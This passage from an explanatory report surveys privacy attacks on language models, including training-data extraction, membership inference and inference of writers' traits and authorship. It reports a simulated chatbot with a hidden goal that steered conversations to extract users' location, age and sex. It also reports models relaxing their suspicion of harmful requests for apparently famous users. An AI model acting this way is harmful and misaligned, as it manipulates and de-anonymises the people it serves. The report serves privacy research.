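If a commercial model can reproduce a novel, there is some reason to think it could also reproduce a private person's address. Training stores contact details in the same way as fiction, and ChatGPT did output real people's details. The book study adds evidence that a commercial model can memorise very long texts and that its safeguards may fail to stop it from outputting them.

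A famous novel is close to the ideal case for memorisation because copies, excerpts and quotations of it recur all over the web, whereas a private person's details may appear on one page. Even for books, being in the training corpus does not guarantee memorisation. All four commercial models failed to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel and the only one of the 13 books on which every attempt failed. Cooper and colleagues ran a similar check with Llama 3.1 70B on *Killer Instinct*, a novel in that model's training corpus, and found practically no sign of memorisation. If a model can memorise so little of a whole published book, it will usually not memorise a phone number that appears only once.

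A book's opening is also easy to find. An attacker can prompt a model with the first sentence of *1984*, then use each page it recites as the prompt for the next. A phone number follows specific words in the training data, which an attacker without the source page has to guess. If the attack works, it produces only ten digits, and the attacker has no printed copy to check them against, as they would with a novel.

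Memorised text can also be impractical to extract. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by Cooper and colleagues' measure. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly output word for word within 100,000 attempts, even when given the preceding 50 tokens. Allowing small errors raised this to 18.7%.

The book results are therefore good evidence of what safeguards fail to stop, but they don't reliably indicate how much a model has memorised about an ordinary person. They apply best to people whose details appear repeatedly on the web in the same wording.

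### Looking for one particular person

Untargeted extraction harms the people whose details happen to come out, but it is a poor way to look up a particular person. Two hundred dollars' worth of ChatGPT queries exposed dozens of people, a small fraction of those who appear in a web corpus. An attacker also can't easily control what comes out. Carlini and colleagues found 273 of their memorised GPT-2 samples by prompting the model with short snippets of web text. None of these samples came back reliably when they reused the same snippets, but almost all did when they supplied all the text leading up to the memorised part.

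A targeted attack depends on having the right context. Nasr and colleagues tested this on an open model with 6 billion parameters. Only 35% of the test passages that the model completed when given their true beginnings also appeared in its untargeted output, even after it had generated several hundred billion tokens.

In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the context in a prompt has to match the training text. They took 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers from a part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl. They gave seven open models the 200 tokens before each item and checked whether the model produced the item exactly. The attack also worked when they translated the context faithfully into Italian, Spanish, French or German, although web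 searches for a sample of the translations suggested that those translations had never been online. Success fell sharply when they paraphrased the context, even in English.

The paraphrase test most closely represents an attacker who knows a few facts about the target but has never seen the document. That attack is much weaker than one by someone with a redacted copy. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might perform better with a paraphrase.

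Someone could also ask the model directly for the person's number, but studies of verbatim extraction are weak evidence of whether this works. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Sander and colleagues showing that the degree of verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict what ordinary questions can extract. Questions may therefore draw facts about a private person from a model that recites very little text, and none from one that recites novels.

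### Whether membership signals help

Even an attacker with the right context has to choose among several plausible answers. One option is to use membership inference scores to pick the answer that looks most like training text. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training passages, generated 20 candidates for the next 50 tokens of each, and ranked the candidates by 11 different scores.

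The membership scores hardly helped. Picking the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave the exact text in 50.8% of cases, and using the best membership score raised this to about 51%. The gain was again 0.2 percentage points in a rerun with 15,000 passages. Success varied far more with model size, from about 20% at 125 million parameters to 71% at 6 billion.

The success rate of one in two is useful for comparing methods, but it does not measure the risk to a typical passage, because the passages came from a public benchmark whose designers had chosen them to be fairly easy to extract. The rate is still surprising, because each passage occurred only once in the corpus and a single exposure normally has little effect. However, that count includes only exact copies, so the corpus may also have contained near-duplicates.

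Membership scores were more useful for deciding afterwards whether to believe an answer. The best score compares how probable the answer is after the true context with how probable it is on its own. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher 87.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for plain probability. With the cut-off set to accept 5% of wrong answers, it accepted 40.9% of right ones, compared with 37.2% for plain probability.

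How much the filter helps depends on how many of the answers are right to begin with. With 508 right answers and 492 wrong ones, as on the benchmark, it keeps about 208 right and 25 wrong, a precision of 89%. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were right, which may be closer to the real rate for ordinary people's details, it would keep about 4 right and 50 wrong, a precision of about 8%.

### Phone numbers in fine-tuning data

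The odds of extraction change when a developer fine-tunes a model, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised collection such as a company's emails. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on 14,500 general Enron emails and 2,000 emails containing phone numbers, which they included one to five times. They then gave each model the text before a number and checked whether it produced the right digits. The table shows how often the models succeeded, by the number of copies in the fine-tuning data.

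| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

These rates are far higher than anyone should expect for a number that appears once in a web corpus. Training went through the tiny collection three times, so even a number that appeared in it once came up three times, with little other text in between to weaken the memory. The rates may also be somewhat inflated, because the Enron emails have long been public and both models could have trained on some of them before. The attacker again needs the preceding text, which in a company's emails may be a standard signature that any recipient has seen. Unlike most of what researchers extracted from GPT-2 and ChatGPT, a firm's internal emails are not on the web, so the model could be an outsider's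 only source for them.

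## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference can work with less memorisation than extraction requires, because the attacker already has the text and even a small rise in the probability the model assigns to it could reveal that the model trained on it. Most language models do show such a rise, but for a single web page it is usually too small to tell whether the page was in the training data. Several early reports of success came from test sets in which the training texts could be distinguished from the others without this signal.

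### Thresholds on the loss

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe the problem as a game. A referee trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker an item from the training set or a new one from the same source. The attacker examines the model and guesses which it is. In statistical terms, this is a test between two hypotheses about a text *x*:

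H₀: the model trained without *x*

H₁: the model trained with *x*

Every method calculates a score for the text *x* and classifies *x* as a member of the training data if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more members.

The simplest score is the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the attacker guesses "member" if loss(*x*) < τ, where τ is the threshold. But as in extraction studies, a low loss may mean only that a text is easy to predict, and a model may predict an unusual poem badly even after training on it.

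Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the problem on an image classifier. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the loss test was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were. All of the 1% with the highest loss were non-members, so the test could be used with confidence only to show that an image had not been in the training set.

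Some methods correct for a text's difficulty without further training. One, used in the GPT-2 extraction study, divides the loss by the text's zlib-compressed size. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a model assigns higher probabilities to a text's most unusual words if it was trained on that text.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

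Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), measures the difficulty of each text directly. The attacker trains many reference models, similar in design to the target, on random samples of similar data. Half of the samples include *x* and half do not. The attacker then fits one normal distribution to the scores that *x* gets from models that trained on it, and another to its scores from the rest. If *s* is the target model's score, the test calculates

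Λ = N(*s*; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of the normal curve at *s*, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group. A high Λ means that the score looks more like that of a model that trained on *x*.

Suppose the target model's average loss on a forum post is 2.0. Reference models that never saw the post average 2.3, and those trained on it average 2.05, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then Λ is about 79, meaning the observed loss is about 79 times more likely under H₁. If the reference models without the post had also averaged 2.05, Λ would be 1 and the same loss would provide no evidence either way.

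Training new reference models for every text takes a lot of compute. An offline version needs less because it trains only models without *x*, then measures how unusual the target's score would be among their scores. It performed slightly worse in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

### AUC, false positives and base rates

Studies often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve plots the true-positive rate (the share of members the test flags) against the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags) at every threshold.

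AUC is a poor guide to the danger for individuals because it gives weight to thresholds with too many false alarms for any attacker to use. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first is a threat to anybody. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. They tested attacks on a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia sentences for 20 epochs (full passes through the data). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 1.4% of members, while the loss threshold identified 0.1%, no better than chance.

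Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if members are rare. Take a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and run it on 10,000 texts of which 1% are members. It flags 5 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only 5 of 104 positive results are right, or about 5%. In general,

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the two rates and π is the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, which most experiments use, the same test has a precision of 83%. The forum post with a Λ of 79 is subject to the same arithmetic: if 1% of such posts were members, the probability that this one was would still be only about 45%.

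### Test sets that gave the answer away

To evaluate a test, researchers need some texts that they know a model trained on and others that they know it didn't. When the training corpus is secret, many have used dates to separate the two. WikiMIA, a popular test set, treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members of the training data and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Any model trained between those dates should have seen only the older pages, but the older and newer pages also cover different topics.

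Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell texts that were in the training data from texts that weren't, without using any model trained on them. On WikiMIA, checking whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later beat the best published attack, and a classifier that counted words did better still. Methods like these beat the best published attacks on all eight test sets they examined, four of which appear below.

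| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier that never used the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Gutenberg books | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Even a one-month gap produced detectable differences in wording. Papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a particular conference's submission tag. The published attacks may have detected traces of training, but scores on these test sets cannot show that they did.

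### Tests with clean splits

The order of training gives a better way to separate members from non-members. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a copy of Pythia saved partway through its first pass over the corpus. Texts from before that point were members, and texts from after it were non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the corpus, the two groups differed only by chance, and classifiers that counted words had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but not one large enough to be useful.

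Developers sometimes hold back part of a corpus from training, so researchers can compare the held-out texts with the training texts. Researchers usually first remove held-out texts that overlap with the training data, which can bias the comparison because the remaining texts are unusually distinctive. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Meeus and colleagues that a word-counting classifier could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits cleaned in this way.

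In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues dealt with overlap by matching the two groups afterwards. They removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the corpus, then chose members with a similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. Across nine kinds of data and four sizes of OLMo 2, the old zlib score and one other method tied for the best average AUC of the 18 methods tested, at 0.68. Curated maths problems raised that average, because the methods did much better on them than on anything else. On ordinary web pages, the more effective methods averaged 0.62.

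When Shi and colleagues picked members at random instead of matching them, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the plain perplexity score and fell by 0.31 for zlib. A badly matched test set can therefore make a method look better or worse.

### Attacks with thousands of reference models

Most of these methods avoid training reference models, so they might fail more because the attacks are weak than because the models lack evidence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by running LiRA at a scale few attackers could afford. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using more than 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus. Each attack in the main experiments used 128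 of these models.

LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that had trained once on an amount of data suited to its size. The highest was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model scored only 0.553. Training on the same data more than once raised the AUC, from 0.620 to 0.744 for a 44-million-parameter model that trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, and from 0.573 to 0.797 for a larger model that trained for ten epochs. This is consistent with *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which reports that LiRA works better the more a model's loss on unseen data exceeds its loss on training data.

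LiRA, a membership inference attack, was tested on a pool of texts, half of which were in one model's training data. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. None of the 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Membership inference can therefore provide evidence that a text was in the training data even when extracting it is impractical.

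In their OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues gave the attacker an even better reference. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The reference was the official model, trained identically but without the added documents, and no real attacker has a reference like this.

With that advantage, the test had an AUC of 0.767 for previously unseen documents added to the training data once. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it identified only 3.8% of the documents that had been in the training data, or 8.8% with a score that allowed for random variation between tokens. At the 3.8% detection rate, if 5% of the candidates had been in the training data, only 17% of the test's positive results would be correct. Without a reference model, no method had an AUC above 0.566.

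The results behind these averages varied widely by kind of text. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of research papers. Private individuals' writing is more like forum posts, so the overall figures may understate the risk to these people. However, further training the model as an assistant reduced the AUC for the Stack Exchange posts from 0.962 to 0.745. Repetition again made text much easier to detect. The test caught 6% of papers added once, 14% of those added twice, 41% of those added four times and 79% of those added eight times, although the last figures come from only about 100 pairs each.

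Detecting whether a model trained on a whole collection is much easier than detecting whether it trained on a single text, because small differences add up. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. They needed 87 when they used a publicly available earlier version of the model as the reference. Both figures assume that the collection is compared with similar texts outside the training data. Training on some research papers also made the model assign higher probability to other papers, including ones it had never seen. When the researchers compared 13 of those unseen papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

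### Newer signals

Commercial models often return only text, without the probabilities that most tests need. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only the text. The researchers prompt the model with the beginning of a document, collect several continuations and measure how much of the real ending these reproduce in runs of matching words. The method outperformed earlier text-only tests, but it worked less well on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o than on older ones.

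Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests have a weakness because they rely largely on splitting texts by date. They also built a harder set from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which keeps the topic constant but not the date. Another set compares instruction data that a developer used with data it rejected, and the two may differ in style. GPT-4o's resistance could therefore reflect the choice of texts as well as better privacy.

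An attacker with access to a model's weights can examine its internal computations, including attention, which determines how much each token draws on others. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how attention patterns change from layer to layer and when words are removed or replaced. On WikiMIA, it reached an AUC of 0.996 and identified 87.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. But a classifier that only counts words can nearly solve WikiMIA without the model, so it is unclear from this result how much of the signal comes from training. Zaree and colleagues also used MIMIR. It avoids the gap in dates by taking its non-members from held-out data, but it cleans them in the way that Wang and colleagues criticise.

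### Whether a test can prove that a text was used

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that membership inference tests, even those that work on average, cannot provide convincing evidence that a company trained a model on a particular person's writing. A positive result is proof only if it would be very unlikely for a model that was not trained on the text. Measuring that probability would mean retraining the company's model without the text, which an outsider can't do.

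Newer texts that the model cannot have seen are an imperfect comparison because they also differ in date and topic. An author could instead compare the published work with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also changes what other people write online. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random over "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

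The same difficulty affects ordinary people whose words others quote or copy. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that closely resemble a training example but were not in the training set. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for this reason. A company could also contest a correct result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can construct a plausible training record that leaves out the disputed item.

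Other researchers think statistics can solve at least part of the problem. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that picks out suspected training texts while keeping the expected share of wrong identifications under a chosen limit. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even an incomplete list of well-supported matches could give investigators useful leads. But it requires texts that were not in the training data and that resemble the disputed texts in topic, date and source. Zhang and colleagues consider the step of finding such texts unsound for most real cases. Their objection is strongest when the disputed text is a single document and the training corpus is secret. A large collection with comparable unused texts can provide much better evidence, as the OLMo 2 experiment shows.

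Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. A writer can plant a random string, called a canary, in a text before publishing it. If the writer chose the string from a set of size |*X*| and the model ranks it among the *k* most probable, the chance of a false accusation is at most

*k* / |*X*|

To test whether a model was trained on an article, a news site might attach a random nine-digit number to it. If the model ranks that number among the most likely 1% of all possible ones, the test's false-positive rate is at most 1%, because nobody has a reason to quote the number elsewhere. A publisher can also watermark its text by subtly favouring randomly selected words, then look for the same bias in the model's output. The third option is to extract a long passage from the model, which it would almost never produce by chance. Someone who took no precautions before posting can use only extraction,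 which fails for most web pages.

Written records may settle more disputes than any of these methods. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about training on books, relied on documents and the company's admissions rather than technical tests. They also found that tests became much less reliable when the training data contained reworded versions of the disputed texts. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) mentions that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Such a summary may show that a developer used a particular website, but probably not whether a particular person's post was included.

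### When membership itself is private

Revealing that a text was in the training data harms someone when it discloses something the text does not. Suppose an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on messages from its patients. A patient's former partner has a message in which the patient asks to move an appointment but doesn't mention addiction or name the clinic. If a test shows that the model was trained on the message, the former partner learns that the sender was a patient there. Carlini and colleagues consider reliably identifying even a few people in a medical dataset a privacy violation in itself, even if the attack misses many others.

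The clinic's model is also an easier target than a general chatbot. Fine-tuning often repeats a small collection several times, and both repetition and recent exposure make membership easier to detect. The base rate may be higher too, because the former partner would test only messages from people who might plausibly be patients. If one in ten of them was, a test as good as the one for papers with eight copies in OLMo 2 would have a precision of about 90%. A real attacker would lack such a good reference model, so the precision would probably be lower. Mistakes can also cause harm, since someone whose message closely resembles a patient's could be wrongly taken for one. Applying differential privacy during fine-tuning can limit how well any such test works.

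Finding that a page on the open web was in the training data usually reveals very little. It shows that a crawler found the page and a developer's filters kept it, as with billions of others, and anyone who can run the test already has the text. The finding reveals more if the developer selected pages by a sensitive trait, as with posts from a support forum, or if the text came from a private account or a leaked file that the developer should never have had.

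## What a model can tell about a writer from text alone

Extraction and membership inference concern texts in the training corpus, while attribute inference and authorship attribution also work on texts outside it. A model can infer the traits of people whose writing was not in the corpus, but it can rarely name a writer unless the corpus included other writing by that person.

### Inferring traits from ordinary posts

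Models learn to infer writers' traits because doing so helps them predict text. If the first lines of a post suggest that the writer is a teenager in Glasgow, some words become more likely in the lines that follow. *Language Models Model Us* makes this argument and reports that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could guess writers' gender with 80–90% accuracy.

Researchers were already building classifiers to predict writers' age and gender in 2013, for a series of competitions called PAN (*SPARC*, 2026). Each classifier needed its own labelled training examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed that a general-purpose model can do this without such examples. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling the users by hand with up to eight attributes. They then gave each user's comments to nine models and asked for three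 guesses per attribute.

OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct 85.5% of the time, and its three guesses included the right answer 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). It got location right 86.2% of the time, although it had to name the place without a list of options. In one example, it placed a writer in Melbourne from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. The researchers estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

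The labels were the researchers' own judgments, so a model that shared their assumptions could score well even where both were wrong. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using ages and sexes that Reddit users had attached to their own accounts and filtering out comments that stated the answer directly. Staab and colleagues' method, run with the 2024 model GPT-4o, was right 94.8% of the time for the 143 users whom all three tested methods could process. This was easier than naming a city, because an age range counted as correct if it included the true age, and a random guess at sex is right about half the time.

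Khan and colleagues built a second method that links each guess to the posts supporting it, typically about 3% of a user's history. From those posts alone, GPT-4o inferred the trait in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Deleting or rewriting the revealing posts could therefore help protect a user, but people are poor judges of which posts those are. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants were best at noticing when a text revealed a location and usually missed it when a text revealed an occupation.

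Removing explicit details gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes names, places, dates, ages and organisations, and GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that labellers had found easiest to infer. It fell from 69.2% to 61.5% on those they had found hardest, but that was a drop from 9 correct answers to 8 out of 13. The tool misses clues such as local slang because it doesn't classify them as personal data.

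A chatbot can also draw out the clues itself. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden goal steered 224 friendly conversations towards revealing the user's location, age and sex, and guessed right 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 also played the users, so the result shows that such a chatbot is feasible but is weaker evidence of how real people would respond.

Models infer a writer's traits from patterns that hold for most people, so they can misjudge anyone unusual. Formal writing, for example, tends to come from older writers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) presents a case study of three texts chosen to break that pattern. Frontier models misjudged the writers' ages, and the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

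### Stylometry before language models

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, is much older than language models. In 1964, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a classic study of the disputed *Federalist* papers, political essays from the 1780s, which compared how often the possible authors used common words. Writers choose such words without much thought and use them whatever the topic. A later method, John Burrows's Delta (2002), measures the distance between two writers A and B as

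Δ(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ |*z*ᵢ(A) − *z*ᵢ(B)|

where *n* is the number of common words compared and *z*ᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which a writer's use of word *i* differs from the average. An unsigned text is attributed to the candidate with the smallest Δ.

Scientific papers contain a further clue, because researchers often cite themselves. Desai and colleagues mention a 2003 study that identified authors 40–45% of the time from citations alone, and later work that used both text and references to identify who wrote 73% of papers. *AI can crack double blind peer review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system and its implications for double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names.

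General-purpose models then made specialised training unnecessary. Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) built AIDBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if two texts have the same author, or which text in a list shares an author with a given one. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), human researchers and language models tried to pick the author of a short scientific text from a group of experts in related fields. The researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

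All of these methods require candidates or writing samples, but in 2026 users began reporting that models could identify authors without either. *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished essay to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which listed her as the most likely author. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes such reports as "anecdata".

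### One text and no list of names

Desai and colleagues ran the first large test. They gave five models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked who wrote each one. The models had no web access or other tools, and no candidate list or writing samples. The researchers also kept account details out of the models' input, because in an early trial a coding tool had quoted the account holder's email address when attributing one of the account holder's own texts.

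The largest set was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. One researcher, a former programme chair of the conference, ran this part alone, with ethics approval, so the others never saw the reviews. Six people contributed another 398 private reviews. The other four sets were public texts that appeared online since late September 2026. The table shows how often each model named the right person or, for Reddit, the right username.

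| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,136 ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| 398 other private reviews | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| 1,559 public peer reviews | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| 120 language-technology papers | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
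| 206 stories | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| 1,258 Reddit comments | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted small differences in a name, such as an abbreviated first name. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's score to 50.2%. For papers, naming any co-author counted as a correct answer.

Anyone trying to identify an ICML reviewer could also use the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. With that list, Fable 5.2 named the writers of 76.1% of a sample of 2,000 reviews, compared with 55.4% without it. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible score was 84.1%. The model therefore named the writers of about nine in ten of the reviews written by people on the list.

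Models scored low on public peer reviews partly because some reviewers used AI to write them. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and models named the reviewer for only 1–4% of those. Fable 5.2 scored 39.3% on the rest. General-purpose models can also detect AI writing. In another part of the study, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-generated texts and misjudged one of 9,687 human-written ones.

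### New texts by familiar writers

A model might name a text's author because it memorised the text along with the author's name, which is known as contamination. Desai and colleagues consider this unlikely. The authorship of the ICML reviews was never made public, so no website could have linked them to their reviewers. All the public texts appeared after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so that model cannot have trained on them, yet it named the username behind 17% of the Reddit comments. The evidence from the public texts is slightly weaker for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released shortly after the researchers had finished collecting them. But its knowledge cutoff was in June, and it did better on the private ICML reviews than on most of the public sets.

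The models are therefore drawing on what they learned about the writer from other texts. As with the usernames in the *Hubble* experiment, this is not memorisation of a specific text, so blocking a model from reciting training text does not stop it from recognising a writer.

An imitation test supports this explanation. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it to write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and already identified from real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that were neither familiar nor identified. The model evidently holds some profile of certain users that it can use both to recognise and to imitate them. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so the test doesn't show that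 they would fool a human reader.

Models may also recognise people without being asked. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that some models became less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher.

### Exposure, familiarity and effort

On Reddit, recognition works better for people who have posted more, as we would expect if it depends on a writer's other texts. The table groups comments by how often the user had posted in the same forum over an earlier 12-month period.

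| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The pattern was the same for fiction. Fable 5.2 identified 4% of stories by authors with no profile on the book-rating site Goodreads, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings, and all 34 by authors with more than that. Accuracy also varied by forum, from 13% in one about anthropology to 79% in one about the programming language C++. Desai and colleagues suggest that developers may include more programming forums in their training data to improve their models' coding.

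Outsiders can't see what a commercial model trained on, so activity is only a rough substitute for exposure. The researchers better predicted which writers a model could identify by giving it only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and correctly named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by those it rated 3. For Opus 5.5 on Reddit, the rating separated accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for posting activity. One model's ratings also predicted another's accuracy, which suggests their training data covers many of the same people.

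Users can set how much a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning helps most with writers who are only a little familiar to the model. On comments from accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed near 90%. For unfamiliar ones, it was zero at every setting except the highest, where it reached 8%. The little-familiar group contained only 19 accounts, but the result suggests that tests at ordinary settings understate what a model has learned.

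Longer texts were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writer for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Each group had only about 30 stories, and better-known authors may have written the longer ones.

### Topic, content and style

A model could name a paper's author by knowing who works on the topic. To measure this, the researchers took 34 recent papers that Pangram had labelled human-written and gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each. The model offered two names per paper, and its answer counted as correct if either name matched any co-author. It was right for 12% of papers when given five keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. The sample is small, but a similar test on 789 public reviews gave a clearer result. Opus 5.5 identified 2.0% of reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper under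 review, and 28.4% from the review itself.

Much in a text besides its topic can help identify the writer, but not all of it is style. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of public reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. It also correctly named a reviewer who had mentioned being a wellbeing researcher, took a specialist position in a debate about economic growth, and used British spelling with slightly non-native grammar. Together, these quasi-identifiers left few candidates. Style seems to matter more with well-known novelists. Fable 5.2 attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing its clipped sentences and menacing subject matter. These are the model's own explanations, which may not describe how it reached its answer.

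Paraphrasing also indicates how much style contributes to identification. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the six contributors' private reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit, but only from 35% to 31% on papers, where the research itself identifies the authors. Rewriting gave famous writers little protection. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, it correctly attributed 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers did not test the rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, the strongest model.

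### Confidence and wrong names

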